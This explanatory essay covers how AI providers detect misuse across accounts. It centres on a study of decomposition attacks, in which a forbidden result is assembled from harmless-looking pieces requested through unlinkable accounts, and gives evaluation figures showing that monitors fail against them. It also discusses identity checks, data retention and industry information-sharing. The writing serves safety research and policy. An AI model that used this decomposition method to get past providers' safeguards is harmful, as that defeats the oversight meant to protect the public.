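In some cases even a complete conversation doesn't show the harm. The September report describes a company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps. These personalities exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The company's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the company made money from it.

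These disclosures show that linking accounts can uncover misuse that isn't visible in a single conversation, but not how much misuse Anthropic missed or how many innocent accounts it banned. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't check its attributions against the underlying logs. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automatic safeguards and human investigations. A ban comes after at least some of the activity has happened, so this total doesn't show how often Anthropic stopped an attack before giving the attacker useful help.

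Someone seeking a single hazardous fact would leave much less evidence than a company collecting millions of answers. The provider may also have no records to examine. In one of the September cases, a platform for life scientists hid its requests by using a service that retained no data, and the platform's operator regained access within days of a ban. Anthropic concluded that to offer its most sensitive biological capabilities safely, it would need evidence about who its users are and at least some retained data.

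## When an audit cannot tell who holds the answers

Anthropic could trace the distillation campaigns partly because the accounts shared payment methods and acted at the same times. Someone who needs only a few answers may leave no such trail. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, published in August 2026, Sun and colleagues ask how well a monitor can protect a forbidden result when requests for its parts come from accounts the provider can't link.

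### Two worlds with the same log

Sun and colleagues group requests in two ways. A linkable group contains the requests that the provider can connect, for example because they came from one account. An access coalition is the party that ends up holding a set of answers, such as one person with five accounts or five friends who compare notes. The two groupings can differ, since a hundred employees may share one company account and never discuss what they learn from it. Whether a secret gets out depends on the coalition, but the provider can observe only the linkable groups.

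Suppose Ana asks the payroll system for the total salary of all eight people in the department. An hour later, Ben asks for the total of the seven who joined before this year. Ana and Ben might then have lunch together and subtract one total from the other to get the eighth person's salary. Or they might be strangers who each needed a figure for a budget. The log would contain the same names, times and wording in either case.

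A monitor that works from the log must treat the two worlds alike. Releasing the second total to Ben reveals the new hire's salary in the first world. Withholding it prevents that leak but needlessly denies the total to an innocent employee in the second world.

A better classifier might detect that the two totals together reveal a salary, but it still couldn't determine whether anyone has both, because it computes its score from the same log. Sun and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to the model's draft answers, its activations and anything else the provider derives from the requests. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, as did the argument for removing knowledge from the weights. Their theoretical monitor has unlimited computing power and an exact list of what every request contributes, so its failures can't come from misinterpreting the requests.

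### The price of refusing blindly

The monitor can still stop some leaks by refusing requests, even without knowing who will combine the answers. Suppose the questioner needs two totals, and three innocent employees also ask for the first while nine ask for the second. Refusing all four requests for the first total stops the leak and turns away three innocent people, the fewest possible. If the company will accept only one innocent refusal on average, the monitor can do this a third of the time, and the questioner succeeds the other two-thirds.

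Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor can do better under their assumptions. The questioner's lowest achievable chance of success is

success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

*B* is the average number of innocent requests that the monitor refuses during one campaign, counting only requests for pieces of a protected task. *D* is the number it would have to refuse to stop every protected task. It is calculated by taking the number of innocent requests for the least requested piece of each task and adding these numbers together. In the payroll example there is one task, *B* is 1 and *D* is 3.

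The formula assumes that the questioner tries once for each piece and that the provider cannot distinguish the questioner's request from innocent requests for the same thing. A monitor that refuses the questioner's request with probability *r* must then refuse each matching innocent request with the same probability. If there are *c* matching innocent requests, the monitor refuses *c* × *r* of them on average.

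A monitor can reach the bound by tossing one weighted coin for the whole campaign. If the coin lands heads, the monitor takes the piece of each task that does the least harm to refuse, and refuses every request for it. Tossing a separate coin for each task would protect each one just as well, but a questioner who needs only one of the tasks, no matter which, would be more likely to find one unprotected.

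The paper's main example has 91 tasks with 365 required pieces, and one innocent request matches each piece. *D* is therefore 91, and stopping every task means refusing 91 of the 365 innocent requests, or 24.93%. If the provider will refuse at most 1% of innocent requests, *B* is 3.65 and the questioner still succeeds about 96% of the time. Multiplying the number of innocent requests for every piece by the same factor doesn't change these percentages, because *B* and *D* are multiplied by that factor too.

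The result depends on innocent people wanting every piece of the task. If there is a piece that no innocent person wants, the monitor can refuse it without denying them anything, and the task is safe.

### When innocent users are easy to recognise

Suppose instead that nearly all requests for department totals come from the finance office, which uses the same account every month. The monitor can refuse an unfamiliar account's first request for a total and allow later requests from that account. The finance office is refused once, which hardly matters after a few years of monthly reports, but someone who tries only once from a new account gets nothing.

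Sun and colleagues compared this case with its opposite on their full set of 11,393 innocent requests, changing only how the requests were grouped. When all the innocent requests for each piece came from one stable group, the monitor could stop every task by refusing about 0.80% of them. When each innocent user appeared as a new group, it had to refuse 17.54% to do the same.

They also tried 800 random groupings between these extremes, letting the monitor refuse at most 1% of the innocent requests. The questioner's median success rate was 80%, and 90% of the groupings gave a rate between 36% and 91%. The protection a real provider could get therefore depends heavily on how its ordinary customers behave, which outsiders can't observe.

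Repeated attempts remove the advantage of recognisable groups, because the questioner learns something about what the monitor allows from each refusal, while the monitor never gets feedback on whether it refused the right person.

### Ten policies on invented tasks

To test practical monitors, Sun and colleagues began with 500 invented programming tasks in computer security, which they ran only in an isolated environment. They used nine for development. Of the other 491, they kept the 262 that met their conditions for a decomposed task (given in the first section) and whose pieces worked when combined.

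Each piece also needed innocent requests for the same thing. Language models wrote these, varying the setting, organisation and style, and automatic tests confirmed that the answers supplied the same function. The main dataset contains the 91 tasks that had at least ten such requests for every piece. Another 1.5 million unrelated requests, mostly from real chatbot conversations, represented ordinary traffic.

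In each run, the researchers secretly assigned one of the matching requests to the attacker and the rest to innocent users. They rotated the assignment so that a policy couldn't succeed by recognising particular wording.

The researchers tested ten policies. One did nothing, eight were monitors that a provider could run, and the tenth had the exact list of what each request supplied. A policy was acceptable if it refused at most 1% of the matching innocent requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table gives results for six policies on 21 tasks reserved for the final test, with one attempt per piece.

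| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matching innocent requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Approximate list of pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Exact list of pieces | 0% | 22.3% |

No policy stopped more than about 2.4% of attacks within the limits. The policy with the exact list stopped them all, but only by refusing far too many innocent requests. It refused more than the theoretical minimum of about 17.1% for the same requests because it had to decide on each request before knowing which would follow.

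The running summary cut the attackers' success rate to 2.5% on 11 groups of related tasks that the policies' developers had not used. It did so by refusing 64.7% of the matching innocent requests.

The comparison is unfavourable to the practical monitors. For TwinGate and the clusters, the selected settings blocked nothing. The four policies that used a language model as judge relied on a small one, with about 2 billion weights, and showed it only the first 400 characters of each request. In nearly all the innocent requests, those characters contained background material and not the question. The TwinGate adaptation originally processed less than 5% of each relevant request. After Sun and colleagues corrected this, it recognised requests for protected pieces better but still blocked nothing within the limits.

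The experiment is therefore little evidence of how well a carefully built monitor would recognise the pieces. The result for the exact list is more informative, because that policy made no recognition mistakes and still could not distinguish the attacker from anyone else.

### How realistic the assumptions are

That failure was partly due to the test's design. The researchers chose the attacker's request at random from those that matched, so its wording could not have identified the attacker. Real questioners may be less careful, asking for the pieces in an order that reveals their purpose or reusing a payment card. Sun and colleagues don't claim to know how often real attackers are indistinguishable from other users, and they point out that no public dataset records who pools answers.

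The innocent demand was artificial too. A language model can easily invent ten harmless reasons to want a piece of code, but that doesn't show ten real customers would ask for it. Where demand is low, the provider can refuse a piece and turn away few innocent customers. Some tasks may also share pieces, so one refusal can block several tasks. When the researchers merged pieces so that 80% were shared, the cost of stopping every task fell from 17.54% to 13.41%.

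Software also suits a questioner unusually well, because they can check the pieces by running them. In the formula, a task counts as complete once the monitor has released every piece. A novice assembling laboratory instructions might have every piece and still fail, for the reasons seen in the laboratory trial. In that case, the bound still describes who obtains the answers, but it overstates how many people could use them.

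A provider might also measure refusals as a share of all innocent requests. In one simulation, requests for protected pieces made up only 0.061% of innocent traffic. At that share, the policy with the exact list could stop every one-attempt attack by refusing less than 0.02% of all innocent requests, but it would refuse about a quarter of the innocent requests for protected pieces. Those refusals would affect the specialists who most need the answers, much as Anthropic's refusal rate is low on average but high for biologists.

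Finally, the analysis assumes that the questioner can use as many unconnected identities as necessary, at no cost. Providers can do more about this assumption than about the others. Sun and colleagues agree that their result no longer applies if a provider has reliable evidence of who is behind an account, can make new identities expensive, or can control what happens to the answers.

### Checking who the user is

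Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the identity verification the company is introducing for certain capabilities and as part of its routine integrity checks. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona, which holds the images. Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as during an appeal, but doesn't keep copies.

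If every account required such a check, a person with five accounts would be much easier to detect, because payroll records would show that "Ana" and "Ben" were the same employee. The records wouldn't show whether two real employees had shared answers over lunch. Identity checks therefore make pooling harder, since the questioner has to recruit other people or obtain their documents, but they don't prevent it.

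The drawback is that people must hand sensitive documents to a company, and those without a suitable document lose access. Anthropic doesn't accept digital driving licences, student cards or photocopies. TechRadar reported that some users feared the company might store their data or use it for other purposes. Anthropic says it won't train models on the data and will use it only to confirm identity and meet its safety and legal obligations.

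Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as another option. In principle, these could show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account, without revealing who the person is.

### Vetting specialists

A provider can also ask what a user needs the answers for. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better access to AI, describes a process in which a defender applies for access and the developer or a third party checks the organisation's legal status, its security practices and sometimes individual staff. For the riskiest models, it suggests limiting access to secured terminals in controlled facilities.

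OpenAI already runs a programme of this kind, Daybreak Access (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), which reduces refusals for approved security work. Applicants go through an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since October 2026, individual members have also needed a paid plan and a physical security key, as OpenAI explains in its member guide. Only the higher of the programme's two tiers reduces refusals on the company's Astra model.

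In terms of the bound, vetting helps by making innocent users recognisable. If security specialists ask their sensitive questions through approved accounts, fewer innocent requests for the same pieces arrive through ordinary accounts. This lowers *D* on the ordinary service, so the provider can refuse a piece to everyone there while turning away fewer innocent requests. A blanket refusal would also withstand repeated attempts.

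The scheme still disadvantages people who can't get approval. OpenAI doesn't offer it in every region and rejects applicants under 18. It also removed some members' access after an error in its own verification process and invited them to reapply, without guaranteeing they would get it back. An independent researcher may have a good reason to ask a question but no institution to vouch for it.

Biology has no equivalent on the same scale. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind SecureBio's refusal tests, notes that checks based on institutional affiliation exist in neighbouring fields but that nobody has systematically used them for AI and biosecurity. It lists obstacles including shared credentials, faked identities, and uneven oversight between institutions, and adds that confirming who someone is doesn't establish what they intend.

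### Making accounts expensive

A fee or a delay for each new account would limit how many identities a questioner could use. The distillation campaigns moved to other accounts when Anthropic banned some, which suggests that the current barriers to getting accounts don't deter a company.

Small campaigns may be even harder to deter by charging for accounts. The tasks in Sun and colleagues' dataset have between two and six pieces, so a questioner who tries each piece once needs at most six identities. A charge high enough to discourage someone from opening six accounts would also exclude many students and people in poorer countries who want only one.

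OpenAI's requirements for individual security specialists come closer to making extra accounts hard to get, because each approved account needs a subscription, a security key and a successful identity check. The identity check probably matters most, since a questioner can buy another key more easily than another verified identity. But a provider could hardly require all of this of every user of a free chatbot.

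### Keeping records without reading them

Identity checks help an audit only if the provider still has the earlier answers. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. The requirement also applies to customers whose contracts had promised zero data retention, under which a provider deletes the content once it has handled a request. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. The company already kept data from its consumer plans.

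By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the retained conversations. If an automatic system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records the access. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. A 30-day record would include both of the payroll colleague's questions if they came in the same week, but not if they came two months apart.

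Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing. Automatic systems look for patterns across a customer's related requests. The content stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with the customer's keys, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies' policies as opposites.

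They have since become more alike. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's programs scan a rolling window of traffic, and any warnings go to the customer's staff for review. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, which the company has kept up to date since the release of Fable 5.2 in November, eligible customers can use the public Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until the system is ready.

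OpenAI normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and customers need its approval for zero retention. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw that option for particular models and customers after giving written notice. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it, if it needs to do so to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

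These systems protect customers' privacy better than an ordinary log, and they should help a bank discover that someone has stolen an employee's login. They are less suited to finding people who pool harmless answers. If the programs examine each customer's records separately, they can't connect a total requested through one company with a total requested through another. A warning that contains only a category and a severity doesn't help connect them, because neither total would trigger one by itself. Warning the customer also does little good when the customer is the one misusing the model.

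Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses Claude to summarise conversations without private details, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts the groups instead of the conversations. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation had broken the rules. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups with too few accounts or conversations. That rule makes sense for studying how people use a chatbot, but it could also hide one person asking questions from three accounts.

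This kind of private analysis can reduce the number of people who read users' messages, but it can't provide evidence that isn't in the messages.

### Sharing between providers

A questioner can also get one answer from each of several companies. If one payroll service gave out the first total and a rival gave out the second, neither would have a record of both.

Leading American developers exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, describes a voluntary arrangement, open only to members, for sharing information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their safeguards.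 According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the information about threats can cover potential attackers and technical signs of an attack.

This can help a company recognise a known attacker who moves to its service. It would not reveal the payroll colleague, whom neither company had any reason to suspect. To find that person, the companies would also have to compare harmless requests, and so share a large part of what innocent customers ask. They would need a common way to identify users, and each customer would have to trust every participating company with the records. A person wrongly flagged by one provider might also lose access to all of them.

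Many developers don't belong to the forum, including the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation. A questioner could get the missing information from one of their models.

### Controlling how people use the answers

The remaining option is to limit what users can do with an answer. Providers now do this mostly by contract. OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of its application page for organisations, includes the terms in English. Customers may use the special access only for approved defensive work by their own staff. They may not share their credentials or sell access, and the usual limits on their liability don't apply if they break these rules.

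Such terms give people with something to lose a reason to comply, and they let OpenAI end a customer's access. But they can't stop two employees of an approved company from comparing answers in private. OpenAI warns on the same page that it doesn't expect the programme to prevent all misuse.

Technical restrictions can go further. Sun and colleagues suggest limiting which tools an account can use and running code in an isolated environment. In the payroll example, the system could use a department's total to check whether a planned raise fits the budget, then tell the manager only "yes" or "no". Enough of these answers could still reveal the total, so the provider would have to limit these questions too. The manager also couldn't use the total for anything the designers hadn't foreseen.

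OpenAI restricts who can use GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised security model, and where the model can run. An organisation needs separate approval and must connect from an internet address on an approved list. An organisation with zero data retention must also use Private Safety Processing.

Some checks can take place outside AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how companies that make DNA to order can verify their customers and examine several orders together. These checks apply whichever model, if any, a customer consulted. But the review finds no binding verification system for DNA orders or for access to models.

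Measures that depend on accounts don't work for a model that people can download. Someone who runs Beam on their own computers has no account with Reflection AI, leaves no log, and can remove any filter that came with the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the decision to release a model's weights determines whether anyone can enforce later safeguards. It adds that EU rules exempt openly released models from some obligations that apply to other general-purpose models.

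Downloadable models also affect the safeguards on hosted ones. Sun and colleagues counted a task as protected only if the attacker's local model couldn't complete it without the hosted service. As downloadable models improve, fewer tasks will meet that condition, and for the other tasks it won't matter whether a hosted provider can link accounts.
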